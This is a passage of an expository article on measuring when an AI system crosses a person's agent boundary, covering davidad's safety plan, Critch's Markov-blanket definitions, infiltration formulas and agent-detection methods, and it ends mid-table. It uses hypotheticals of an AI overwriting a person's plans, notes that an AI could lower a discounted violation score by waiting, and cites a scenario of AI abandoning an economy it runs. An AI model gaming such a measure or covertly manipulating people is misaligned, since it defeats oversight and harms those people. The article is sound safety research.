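# Measuring when an AI system crosses an agent's boundary

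## What an agent's boundary is and what a measure of it is for

In AI safety research, an agent's boundary is the part of the agent through which it perceives and acts. It separates the agent's interior, such as a person's thoughts or a cell's chemistry, from its environment, which is everything outside the agent, including AI systems. Some researchers hope to make powerful AI systems safe by forbidding them to violate the boundaries of people and other agents. This rule is of little use unless someone can tell, from a description of what happened, whether a violation occurred and how bad it was. Researchers have proposed measures for this that draw on information theory and the mathematics of cause and effect, but nobody appears to have tried one on a real person and a real AI system.

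### Three boundaries

The usual example of a boundary is a cell membrane. Nutrients and chemical signals enter through channels and receptors, waste and other signals leave, and the outside affects the chemistry inside mostly through this traffic. Heat gets through regardless, which is one reason not to expect any boundary to be perfect. A needle through the membrane also changes the chemistry inside, but without using any of the channels.

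Skin and senses do the same for a person. An argument changes a listener's mind through their ears, and the listener can weigh it. A drug slipped into the listener's glass may change their mind just as much, but the listener never sees, hears or tastes it.

A firewall separates a local network and its users from the rest of the internet and lets through only the traffic its rules permit. Malware on a memory stick carried into the office can reach the machines inside without passing through the firewall. In *Agent membranes and causal distance*, Chris Lakin uses "computational membrane" for a computer system that verifies the information it receives and signs the information it sends.

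All three examples are on a list by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, which Lakin quotes in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023). A garden fence and a national border are on it too. What they have in common, on the definition that Critch (2022) gives in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, is a way of dividing up the world. He splits the complete state of the world into four parts:

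- the interior, V, which he calls the viscera;
- the perceptions, P, meaning the features of the boundary that the environment mostly controls;
- the actions, A, meaning the features of the boundary that the interior mostly controls;
- the environment, E.

The parts need not occupy separate regions of space. Influence should run inward through P and outward through A, at least approximately. Critch also requires that the interior and the boundary together make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going. A thermos flask separates inside from outside rather well, but it fails this condition because it makes no decisions.

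A *crossing* is an influence between an agent's interior and its environment that bypasses both perception and action. A *violation* is an influence on the agent that a safety rule ought to forbid. Much of the disagreement about measures is over whether the two words can be treated as synonyms.

### What a measure would be for

Much of the interest in measuring violations goes back to David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad. His *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022) sketched a plan for using a very capable AI system without having to trust that it will behave well. People would use AI tools to help them write an explicit model of the world that other people can read. A planning algorithm would search for a policy, which is a rule for what the system does in each situation. A checking program would then have to prove, relative to the model,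 a bound on how badly the policy can do against a list of safety conditions. The plan depends on that list, and somebody has to write the conditions as formulas because a program can't check an instruction like "be good".

davidad's bet is that the formula can leave out most of what people value. He calls this the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, "deontic" being the philosophers' word for whatever concerns duties and prohibitions. According to the hypothesis there exists a set of features of finite stretches of world history, features that humans can understand, each of which is a number no greater than zero. The hypothesis then makes two claims about them:

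- If all the features stay near zero, existential safety is highly probable. (Roughly: humanity comes through with its future intact.)
- Technology within the reach of science can, with high probability, hold them all at zero.

The hypothesis would be trivial without the feasibility claim, because a ban on all influence of anyone on anyone would satisfy it, even though no technology could enforce such a ban. According to a footnote to the plan, the score would at first cover only the AI system's own effect on the features, so that people's crimes would not count against the system.

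davidad was looking for a property, which he labels Q, that meets two conditions. Everything that humanity would endorse if it knew more and had thought longer (the "coherent extrapolated volition" of the AI safety literature) must imply Q, and Q must imply that the AI does not kill everyone. The gap between these two is vast, and davidad found it plausible that some natural property lies inside it, largely because Critch and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant had made progress in formalising boundaries.

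One of his analogies, which Lakin quotes in *Safety First* from two other writers' explanation of the plan, is about protecting your hearing. You can be confident that music will not damage your hearing without understanding music, as long as the sound level stays below 80 decibels. A boundary measure would serve the same purpose as the sound meter.

According to *Safety First*, a system that only guards boundaries could save people from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, because it grows inside the boundary. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, from August 2023, davidad proposed specifying the absence of a catastrophe and then perhaps adding a few constructive tasks, such as supplying clean water. The sources differ on how long a partial specification has to hold. According to the explanation that Lakin quotes, davidad is hopeful about relying on one for a few weeks,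 but doing so for decades could be risky. However, davidad's own plan allows for a top-level policy that runs for some number of decades.

A commenter under Lakin's compilation raises a stronger objection. In the commenter's scenario, AI systems automate the whole economy, wait until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stop maintaining it. People die out, although nothing has intruded on anyone. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised its support, withdrawing it would be theft. That reply needs a theory of promises as well as a theory of boundaries, and it doesn't apply to an AI that promised nothing. The scenario seems a good argument against the idea that guarding boundaries is sufficient for safety, but a boundary measure could still be one feature among several.

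davidad's hope is narrower. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue with Lakin (February 2024), he agreed that protecting boundaries will not cover all of safety. He wrote that his ultimate goal was to "formalise injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy" and, at the most ambitious, against excluding humans from cooperation, a division he took from the philosopher Garrett Cullity. He also gave the standard example of a crossing that is not a violation, in which a patient consents to surgery to remove a tumour and an overzealous protector of boundaries would prevent the operation. davidad hoped that "boundary protocols", an idea he credits to Critch, would handle such cases, but admitted that he did not see how to fill in the mathematics.

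Critch's stated goal, quoted in Lakin's compilation, is to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. His reason, in *Part 3a*, is that a boundary has a relatively objective meaning, which observers with different values can verify. Parties who agree on little else can still agree on how much information two things share, or on what caused what, so he expects rules in those terms to be more widely accepted than rules about particular people's tastes. He marks this as speculation, though he suspects there is a theorem behind it. Even if he is right, agreement on a measurement does not show that the measure responds to what hurts people. A boundary measure is at least more specific than an impact measure, which penalises an AI system for how much it changes the world or what anyone can achieve in it.

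davidad carried his plan into Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists him as technical advisor. The current thesis, which Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, set out as programme director in May 2026, concentrates on tools for formal verification, with cybersecurity as the first application and an end date in late 2027, and nothing in it concerns the boundaries of agents.

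### Six definitions

**Entropy** is the amount of uncertainty in a variable, in bits. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

**Mutual information** is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

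I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Suppose a friend looks at a fair coin and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten, at random. Before the report you lack 1 bit. After it you lack 0.47. So the report carries 0.53 bits about the coin, and the coin carries just as much about the report, since the quantity is symmetric.

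**Conditional mutual information** is what one variable tells about another to someone who already knows a third:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z).

Suppose two fair coins, X and Y, are flipped independently, and Z records whether they match. Knowing X alone reveals nothing about Y. But someone who also knows Z can work out Y from X, so the coins share one bit of information given Z. Conditioning on another variable can therefore raise mutual information as well as lower it, which matters a lot when choosing what to condition on.

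None of these quantities shows which variable acts on which. That requires a **causal graph**, which has a node for every variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. If a machine flips a fair coin and, on heads, lights a lamp and rings a bell, its graph has an arrow from the coin to the lamp and another from the coin to the bell. The graph has no arrow between the lamp and the bell, although the two share 1 bit of mutual information.

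An **intervention** sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The notation is do(X = x). With the machine left alone, anyone who sees the lamp lit can be certain that the bell is ringing:

P(bell | lamp on) = 1.

Switch the lamp on by hand, and the bell still depends on the coin:

P(bell | do(lamp on)) = 1/2.

A **Markov blanket** is a set of variables that, once known, make what lies inside the blanket statistically independent of what lies outside. Suppose a clerk in a locked room flips a fair coin, writes the result on a slip and pushes it under the door to a guard, who reads it aloud. Anyone who has read the slip learns nothing more about the coin from the guard's call, so I(coin; call | slip) = 0 and the slip is a blanket between the coin and the call.

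Suppose now that the clerk writes down the wrong face one time in ten, and the guard looks through the keyhole and calls out the true one. The call now carries information that the slip does not, and the conditional mutual information rises to 0.47 bits. The keyhole is a crossing, and the number measures how much information leaks through it. But if the clerk made no mistakes, the guard could look through the same keyhole and the number would be zero. Influence can therefore get past the blanket even when no information does, which is a large part of why there is more than one kind of measure.

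Critch describes a boundary as an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because influence enters through perception and leaves through action, and approximate because some influence always leaks. In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Lakin builds the corresponding graph in steps. He starts with a person who influences their own next state, adds an environment that does the same, and then puts a boundary between them. In the ideal case, no arrow connects the person's interior directly to the environment.

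### Ada and the offer

All of this fits into a model small enough to work out by hand. Ada has received an offer. Her interior V is her current plan, a single bit that is 1 if she plans to accept and 0 if she plans to refuse. Her perception P is a one-bit message, which might report whether the price has gone up. Her action A is also one bit and carries out the plan she had one step earlier. An AI system outside her boundary has a one-bit state E, set by a new fair coin flip at each step and independent of her plan, her action and the message she is reading.

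Normally Ada's next plan is a fixed function f of her present plan and the message. With probability q, which a separate random draw settles, the AI's bit overwrites it. Writing t for the present step:

- A(t+1) = V(t)
- V(t+1) = f(V(t), P(t)) with probability 1 − q
- V(t+1) = E(t) with probability q

The model doesn't specify how the overwriting happens. It could be done by a drug or an electrode, but not by a persuasive message, because a message would arrive through P.

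When q is 0, the graph has no arrow from E to V, and the AI can affect Ada's plan only through what she perceives. When q is 1, she still reads her messages and acts on her plans, but every plan comes from the AI. When q is between 0 and 1, the overwriting bit will sometimes match the plan Ada would have formed anyway. It is not obvious whether the AI has violated her boundary in those cases, and the measures may differ on them.

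The measures fall into three families. Measures of information flow, such as Critch's formulas, count the bits that pass between interior and environment without going through perception or action. Lakin, in *Agent membranes and formalizing safety*, takes a low inward flow as the sign that nothing has pierced the boundary. Measures by intervention set the AI's bit to 0 and then to 1, and compare the effects on Ada's next plan. Measures of influence on decisions score how badly Ada's own rule f predicts what she then plans and does.

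## Choosing the protected region and its permitted channels

Before measuring a crossing, we have to sort the variables of the world into interior, action, perception and environment. This was easy in Ada's case because her model has only four variables. A real person also has a phone, a medicine cabinet, a garden and a family, and the mathematics doesn't determine which category each belongs in.

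*«Boundaries», Part 3a* requires that the four parts together account for the complete state of the world and that no detail appear in two of them. Each variable must therefore go in exactly one part, and that choice determines which influences a measure will count.

### Ada's phone and her medication

Suppose Ada has a poor memory. In the evening she saves her plan as a one-bit note on her phone, and in the morning she reads the note and adopts whatever plan it contains. One night the AI system replaces the note with the result of a fresh coin flip.

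If the phone belongs to the environment, the AI has changed something outside Ada, and the change reaches her when she reads the screen. Someone who knows what she read learns nothing more about her plan from the AI's coin flip, so 0 bits have bypassed her perception. If the phone belongs to her interior, the coin flip enters the interior when the AI rewrites the note. Nothing she has perceived predicts the flip, so 1 bit has bypassed her perception, even though the AI's action is the same in both cases.

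Treating the phone as part of Ada has some philosophical support. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, the philosopher Andy Clark argues that the boundary the Markov property defines for a biological agent is neither unique nor fixed. He takes this to support the view that a mind can extend into the body and the surrounding world.

With Ada's medication, the same move makes a crossing disappear. She takes a daily tablet that steadies her mood. If the protected region is only her brain, the drug in her blood is part of the environment, and every dose is a crossing because it changes her plans without her perceiving it. If the drug in her blood is part of the interior, its effect on her mood no longer counts as a crossing. The crossing happens earlier, when the tablet enters her body. Adding swallowing to the permitted channels, on the grounds that eating is normal, would remove that crossing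 too, but then a drug slipped into her glass would not count as a crossing either.

### Dividing the boundary

People who agree on where the boundary is must still divide it into perception and action. Scott Garrabrant, in a comment under *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, praised the definition but disliked this division. He would define the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing from the interior, and the perceptive part as the smallest that contains all the information flowing from the environment. The two parts would together cover the boundary but might overlap. He also wanted to treat the boundary as belonging to both the agent and the environment.

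Critch replied that the overlap is avoidable. For each feature of the boundary, one can use the Shapley value to decide how much the interior controls it and how much the environment does. The Shapley value is a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. If v is the credit that a set of contributors earns together, the interior's share is

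½ [v(V) + v(V, E) − v(E)].

Critch did not specify what v should measure, but bits are an obvious candidate. Suppose Ada and a visitor each hold out a hand half the time, independently, and shake hands only if both do. There are 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether a handshake happens. Ada's intention alone accounts for 0.31 of them, and so does the visitor's. Each therefore gets a share of ½ (0.31 + 0.81 − 0.31), or 0.41 bits, and someone has to break the tie arbitrarily. If the handshake counts as an action, the visitor influences it without going through Ada's perception. If it counts as a perception, Ada influences it without going through her actions. Either way, a measure would register a leak even though the handshake is friendly.

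Garrabrant granted that a rule like Critch's could produce a clean division by definition, but he doubted that the resulting categories were natural. Some parts of the boundary would seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. He added that he used "wrong" to mean only that he would like the model to be slightly different, and that in most cases he did not know how to change it.

Garrabrant also objected to how Critch treats time. Critch models the world as a sequence of complete states, each depending only on the one before, so everything in it persists along one global clock. Garrabrant thinks time is itself mostly about one thing screening off another, in the sense that someone who knows the present completely learns nothing more about the future from the past. Since boundaries are also mostly about screening off, he thought it especially important to get time right here. His own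 framework, finite factored sets, could not yet represent the direction in which information flows.

The length of a step is a more practical worry, though Critch did not consider it crucial. Suppose a model samples Ada once an hour. Between two samples she can receive a message, read it and change her plan. The environment at the first sample then helps to predict her plan at the second, even given everything she was perceiving at the first. An ordinary message would look like a crossing because the samples are too far apart.

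### An agent that moves

So far the list of interior variables has stayed the same from one step to the next. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski (2023) presented an argument against using a fixed list, and he credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat. Lakin's *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates it with a grasshopper. The model's variables are the physical properties of small regions of space-time, and the grasshopper may hop in either of two directions, depending on the stimulus.

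A Markov blanket is a fixed set of these variables. It is easy to draw one around the grasshopper before it hops. After the hop, the left and right regions each contain the grasshopper in some runs and bare grass in others. If the interior includes both regions, it is always partly grass, and if it leaves one out, the grasshopper is sometimes outside its own boundary.

Observing where the grasshopper landed does not help, because whether a set of variables is a blanket depends on the model's probabilities before any values are observed. Once all the values are known, every variable is trivially independent of every other, so any set would qualify. An agent that stays still or moves predictably avoids this problem, but nearly everything worth calling an agent responds to its surroundings. The modeller could give the grasshopper its own node, which represents it wherever it goes, but would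 then have already found the agent and would not need a blanket to identify it.

John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, replied in the comments that this notion of a blanket is too narrow. He argued that a blanket can be any random variable, not just a set of the model's own nodes, as long as one group of variables is independent of another given its value. Demski explained that such a blanket could consist of variables such as the temperature of the skin and the light falling on it. Calculating these from the physical state of the world would take a complicated rule because the skin keeps moving, but they would be defined wherever Ada is, whether at home or on a train.

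Demski then added a note to his post conceding that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket has to relate nicely to a causal model. He reported that Eisenstat was "somewhat satisfied" too. But Demski guessed that dropping the assumption means losing causal properties. Critch wants a boundary with inputs and outputs, which requires influence to have a direction.

The direction gets lost because setting Ada's skin temperature, unlike intervening on one small region, has no definite meaning. Someone could bring it down to 30 degrees by opening a window, handing her an ice pack or giving her a drug that narrows her blood vessels, and each would affect the rest of her differently. The result of do(skin temperature = 30) therefore depends on the method, so it is unclear what an arrow from her skin to her interior would mean.

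One commenter suggested fixing this by defining a second, coarser causal model and requiring that interventions on the small regions translate consistently into interventions on the coarse variables. Skin temperature would then qualify only if every way of setting it had the same effect on all the other coarse variables. Skin temperature alone would probably fail such a demanding test.

Another commenter observed that Critch already defines the boundary as a function of the state of the whole world, so it can depend on where the agent is. Eisenstat's argument therefore defeats a fixed list of places but is much weaker against Critch's definition. But somebody still has to write the function. This may be tolerable for a safety rule, because people who want to protect Ada already know who she is and could keep track of her. Critch's definition doesn't help find agents that nobody has identified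 yet.

### Blankets in the model and blankets in the world

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, objects to how the literature on the free energy principle uses Markov blankets. The principle is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of how living things and other self-organising systems persist, and in it a Markov blanket separates each system from its surroundings. The paper distinguishes two meanings of the term. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a property of variables in a statistical model and a tool for whoever uses the model. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. The paper argues that the mathematics supports only the Pearl blanket, and that the claim that a blanket is a real boundary needs added metaphysical assumptions and rests mostly on them.

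Critch has a partial defence. His variables together contain every detail of the world, so his blanket, if it existed, would be a feature of the world rather than of a simplified description. But nobody can write down the complete state of the world, so any measure that people compute will use a model with a manageable number of variables, and its result will depend on that model. Suppose one auditor's model puts the phone inside Ada and another's puts it outside. Both can calculate correctly and still disagree about whether the AI crossed her boundary. Observers with different values can verify the same boundary, as Critch hopes, only once they have agreed on the variables.

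### Finding agents by experiment

Perhaps a procedure could make the choice instead. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects, and they use interventions to find such systems. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

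Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

against 0.30 for a mouse that chooses left. If the experimenter changes the cheese's probability of being on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change will choose left.

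To represent this, Kenton and colleagues give every ordinary variable (choice, position, cheese) a companion, which they call a mechanism variable. It governs how the ordinary variable depends on the others. The companions here are the mouse's decision rule, the iciness of the floor and the distribution of the cheese. The procedure has three steps:

1. Hold all variables fixed except two. Vary one of the pair, and if the other responds, draw an arrow between them. Repeat for every pair. The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the distribution of the cheese.
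2. Cut connections to find out why the rule responds. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, its rule stops responding to the ice, so position was only a means. The cheese has no further effects to cut, and the mouse still adapts to where it is, so the cheese is a goal.
3. Label the variable whose rule adapts as a decision and the variable it adapts for as a goal. Count decisions and goals that are connected in this way as one agent.

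Kenton and colleagues prove that this recovers the right diagram under certain assumptions. These include that the agents optimise perfectly, and that the experimenter can change every mechanism at will and make the agents aware of the change. Making people aware is often easy, because the experimenter can tell them. A thermostat fails the test because it would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but a thermostat together with its designers passes. Similarly, a trained AI system that no longer learns generally fails, but the process that trained it passes.

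The result is incomplete for measuring boundaries. The diagram contains an agent's decisions and the information available at each, which correspond roughly to Ada's actions and perceptions, but it has no separate category for her interior.

The procedure also fails when a human and a robot share a single goal, because it assigns all their decisions to one agent. An AI assistant with exactly the same goals as Ada would be treated as part of her, so nothing it did to her could count as a crossing from outside. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and hope a later version can tell such agents apart.

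They also acknowledge that the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the model omits the real goal, the procedure labels the goal's causes as goals instead. They advise that it should be clear how to measure and set each variable, but they offer no method for choosing variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the mouse's model contains an agent if the modeller draws the mechanism variables and no agent if the modeller leaves them out, although the model is essentially the same. The paper proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness in ordinary causal models instead of a yes-or-no label.

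### Finding agents in recordings

Experiments on people are slow and sometimes indefensible, so it would be convenient to find the protected region from recordings alone. One method starts from measurements of many unlabelled variables over time:

1. Discard the variables that show too little activity.
2. Group the rest into clusters according to how much mutual information they share.
3. Test whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, up to a small leakage that the user chooses to tolerate.
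4. If the test fails, reduce the number of clusters and try again.
5. Sort the variables of each cluster into sensory, active and internal ones, and treat everything else as external.

This method works to some extent on simulated machines with simple controllers, but nobody has made it work on real data. One of the three problems the simulations revealed is that the method quickly merges agents that interact or share resources, because they are not independent of each other. It could easily merge Ada with an assistant she consults all day, even if they have different goals, so it may erase the same boundary that the experimental procedure does.

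Variables that rarely change end up in the wrong group unless the recording is very long. This is a problem for safety, where rare events are often the ones that matter. If an AI system has the means to overwrite Ada's plan but has never used it, recordings of the two won't show the connection.

The method also counts agents that behave identically as a single agent. For example, it counts solar panels in different places as one agent if they all respond to the sun in the same way. This makes sense if only statistics matter, but a rule that protects people has to count them separately even when they do the same thing.

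The method also needs access to an agent's internal variables. An AI system's developers might provide this access, but nobody can record a person's thoughts in that way.

### Labels that change over time

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, address the case of a moving agent. Their algorithm labels each small element of a system, such as a point along a fuse, as object, boundary or environment at every moment. An element's label may change, but an element cannot go from environment to object without first being part of the boundary.

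Behind the labels are three sets of hidden variables, which summarise the environment (s), the boundary (b) and the object (z). From one step to the next,

- s depends on s and b;
- b depends on s, b and z;
- z depends on b and z.

The environment and the object can affect each other only through the boundary. Each element reflects only the summary that matches its label. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels from the summaries and the summaries from the labels, adjusting the model's rules as it goes. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the best-scoring result.

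On the burning fuse, the algorithm usually chose the burning zone as the object. The labels moved along the fuse with the flame and disappeared when it went out. No fixed set of points could have followed the flame this way, so the algorithm meets Eisenstat's objection, at least for flames. It sometimes chose the burnt part of the fuse, but those solutions scored lower.

The results for Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls, were less clear-cut. In the most common solution, the object was whichever balls were swinging, on either side, and the environment was the rest. In the next most common, the stationary balls in the middle were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Both divisions are reasonable, and Beck and Ramstead point out that people see the toy both ways.

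Every node in a causal graph has a blanket, made up of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects, so having one does not set a node apart. Allowing blankets to move makes their number much larger. Beck and Ramstead therefore need an additional principle, and they choose parsimony, by which the best division is the one that gives the simplest description of the whole system.

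Parsimony seems the wrong principle for deciding whom to protect. In a simulation of a cell-like cluster of particles, the algorithm found five objects: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. When the membrane grew structures like flagella, the algorithm labeled it a different object. That may describe the physics well, but a child who grows up should not lose her protection because a new label describes her more compactly.

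Beck and Ramstead also warn that this version of the algorithm is not reliable for prediction. It treats every non-linear effect as noise, and without data its labels soon become uninformative. This is a serious limitation because a safety check on an AI system's plans would need to predict where Ada's boundary will be after the system carries out a plan.

Not everything with a Markov blanket is an agent, either. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out that a rock also has reasonably clear boundaries. The test by Kenton and colleagues would exclude the rock, but it would again require the experiments.

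### Choices that no algorithm settles

Even a perfect detector would return too many regions, because regions with boundaries contain other regions with boundaries. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) quotes a description of the universe as "Markov blankets all the way up, and all the way down", and treats a blanket's strength as a matter of degree that depends on the observer and the scale of observation. Ada's cells have their own membranes, and her immune system destroys infected cells. A rule that protected every region with a boundary would have to defend the infected cells against Ada.

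The same problem arises at larger scales, since some writers on the free energy principle draw boundaries around whole communities. A rule that covers only crossings of a village's boundary doesn't apply to what the villagers do to each other inside it. An AI system that had become part of village life might also count as inside the boundary.

A commenter under *«Boundaries», Part 3a* asked about people whose boundaries are still forming or are fading. A baby grows inside its mother and acquires boundaries gradually, perhaps completing them at ten, fifteen or twenty. A dying person may lose agency over several years. Before birth, the choice of region determines what counts as a crossing. If the fetus is part of its mother's interior, a drug that harms it can cross only her boundary. If it has its own boundary, everything she eats or drinks might cross it. People disagree about the moral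 status of a fetus for reasons that have little to do with information flow, so better data about the flow would not settle the disagreement.

The commenter advised asking which boundaries would be effective given people's situation and goals, rather than starting from fixed boundaries. This is sensible, but it undermines Critch's hope that boundaries can play a special role in bargaining, because people would have to do some of the bargaining beforehand to agree on which boundaries suit their goals.

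Property is the clearest case. If Ada's garden is part of her protected region, a neighbour's falling leaves cross her boundary just as a burglar does. If the garden is outside the region, an AI system can cut down her trees without crossing her boundary. When she sells the garden, it passes from her region to the buyer's without changing physically, so a measure that protects property would need the land register as an input.

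## Counting the information that flows in and out

Once someone has sorted the world into interior, action, perception and environment, Critch has a formula for the traffic in each direction. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* he used conditional mutual information to express how far a real boundary falls short of the ideal causal graph. With a prime for the value of a variable one step later, the definitions of infiltration and exfiltration are

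Infil = Agg I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

Exfil = Agg I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E)

where Agg stands for some way of combining the values from all time steps into one number.

### What each term does

Infiltration is the number of bits that the present environment reveals about Ada's next plan and next action to someone who already knows her present plan, action and perception. The formula includes her next action because other people can sometimes change it without changing her plan, for instance by gripping her hand and moving the pen.

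The formula holds the three variables after the bar fixed to avoid counting correlations that don't come from influence. Suppose Ada told an assistant her plan yesterday and hasn't changed her mind. The assistant's memory now predicts tomorrow's plan well, though the assistant has done nothing to her. Holding V fixed removes this correlation because V includes her current plan, and the memory adds nothing to the prediction once that plan is known. Holding A fixed likewise removes correlations due to actions already under way, such as a half-written signature.

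Of the variables after the bar, P matters most. Suppose the AI sends Ada its bit as a message, so that P = E, and she always follows the instructions in her messages. The AI's bit then gives 1 bit of information about her next plan to someone who knows only V and A, but none to someone who has also read the message. Without P after the bar, every conversation would count as a crossing. Including P means that a lie doesn't count either, since it too arrives as a perception.

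Critch doesn't specify Agg, but mentions averaging, discounted averaging and taking the maximum. The choice matters for rare events. If the AI takes over Ada's plan at one scheduled step out of a thousand, the maximum is 1 bit and the average is 0.001 bits. Under a discounted average, which gives later steps less weight, the AI could lower its score by waiting. Both formulas also require a probability distribution over possible histories, so the result depends on what the person computing it considers possible.

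In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Lakin defines violations as infiltration: "Boundary violations are infiltration across human Markov blankets." He grants that some leakage is unavoidable, since airborne viruses can affect people in ways they can't control, but notes that people work to keep it low. By this definition, a cold is a violation even though nobody committed it, and so is an operation the patient asked for. Critch, more cautiously, thinks a crossing need not be a violation if it respects the organism's own way of deciding.

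### Ada's numbers

In Ada's model, the AI replaces her next plan with the result of a fair coin flip with probability q. Her next action only copies her present plan, which the calculation already conditions on, so only her next plan, V′, affects the result.

Call the plan that her own rule would produce c. Half the time the coin agrees with c anyway, so the AI changes her plan with probability q/2. Someone who doesn't know how the coin landed is therefore uncertain by h(q/2) bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Someone who does know is in one of two positions. If the coin agrees with c, her next plan is certain. If it disagrees, her next plan is the AI's with probability q and her own otherwise, which leaves h(q) bits. Each position comes up half the time, so

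Infil = h(q/2) − h(q)/2.

This gives 0.005 bits at q = 0.01, 0.052 bits at q = 0.1, 0.31 bits at q = 0.5 and 1 bit at q = 1. For small q, the result is close to q/2, the probability that the AI changes her plan.

Computer security has a measure of the same form. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, define the contamination of a program as the information that its trusted outputs carry about untrusted inputs, given the trusted inputs. With the environment as the untrusted input, Ada's present state and perception as the trusted inputs, and her next state as the trusted output, contamination is infiltration. They also define it for a single run, as

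log₂ [P(output | untrusted input) / P(output)],

with both probabilities conditional on the trusted inputs. They suggest that a monitor could use this version while a program is running.

For Ada at q = 0.1, there are three kinds of step:

- The coin disagrees with c and her plan follows the coin: 1 bit. This happens at 5% of steps.
- The coin agrees with c: 0.07 bits, at 50% of steps.
- The coin disagrees and she keeps her own plan: −0.08 bits, at 45% of steps.

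Weighted by how often they occur, these values average 0.052 bits. Such a monitor would give by far its highest value at the steps where the AI changed Ada's plan. When the coin agrees with her own plan, the value is 0.07 whether or not the AI overwrote anything, because V′ is the same either way. So if overwriting Ada's plan with the plan she would have formed anyway is a violation, this measure can't detect it.

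Exfiltration, the outward flow, is the information Ada's present plan provides about the next state of the outside world, beyond what her actions and the world's present state already provide. Suppose a scanner reads her plan with 90% accuracy and nobody could have guessed the plan beforehand. The scan leaks 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits, the same as the unreliable friend's report of a coin flip. If Ada had announced the plan instead, the information would have left through her actions, A, and exfiltration would be 0.

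Because the formula includes P′ as well as E′, exfiltration can oddly be above zero even in an empty room. A person's pupils widen when something interests them. If the pupils count as part of perception, Ada's interior has then affected her perception without any action.

### Transfer entropy and directed information

Infiltration belongs to a family of measures that people have used on brains, markets and weather-like simulations for a quarter of a century. In 2000 the physicist Thomas Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, looked for a way to tell which of two systems drives the other. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show this. Comparing one system's present with the other's future helps, but two systems also look connected when they share a history or respond to the same outside signal. Schreiber's answer was to ask how much the source improves a prediction of the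 target for someone who already knows the target's past. In the simplest case this *transfer entropy* from Y to X is

T(Y → X) = I(X′; Y | X),

which, as *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) points out, is strictly a conditional mutual information and not an entropy. Schreiber added that one can also condition on a known common driver. Infiltration does this with perception, so it is the transfer entropy from the environment to Ada's plan and action, conditional on P.

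Schreiber tested transfer entropy on rows of 100 simulated units in which each unit influenced only the next. In one version, time-delayed mutual information missed the connection because the connection's effects cancelled out, but transfer entropy detected it. In another version, the units sometimes fell into a regular alternating pattern. Mutual information was then 1 bit even though no information was passing between the units, while transfer entropy was zero. Transfer entropy against the direction of influence stayed consistent with zero throughout. These results suggest that transfer entropy could help distinguish an AI that steers Ada from one that merely keeps the same daily routine as her.

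The result for a real person was less clear. In recordings of a sleeping patient with apnoea, more information seemed to flow from heart rate to breathing than the other way. Schreiber warned that both could have been responding to a trigger he hadn't recorded.

*Directed information*, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, comes from the study of communication channels with feedback, where the receiver's replies influence what the sender transmits next. Ordinary mutual information between the two complete records mixes both directions. Massey's quantity separates them by adding up, step by step, what the inputs so far reveal about the newest output, given all earlier outputs:

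Σᵢ I(X₁…Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁).

Massey conditions on the whole past of the output, whereas Critch conditions only on the present. This can matter if, for example, the AI wipes Ada's plan every morning and restores the one she had a week earlier. Massey's measure gives 0, because someone who knows her complete record learns nothing new from the AI. Critch's measure could give up to 1 bit, because her present state may not reveal what the old plan was. Critch's version seems better for safety here, because the AI has plainly interfered with Ada, even though it used her own old plan.

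### Joint and duplicate causes

The family has well-known faults, and infiltration inherits them. In each of these cases the AI tampers with Ada's plan at every step:

| What the AI does | I(V′; E) | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces her plan with a coin flip | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Reverses her plan if the coin lands heads | 0 | 1 bit |
| Replaces her plan with a coin flip and shows her the coin as it does so | 1 bit | 0 |
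| Always replaces her plan with "accept" | 0 | 0 |

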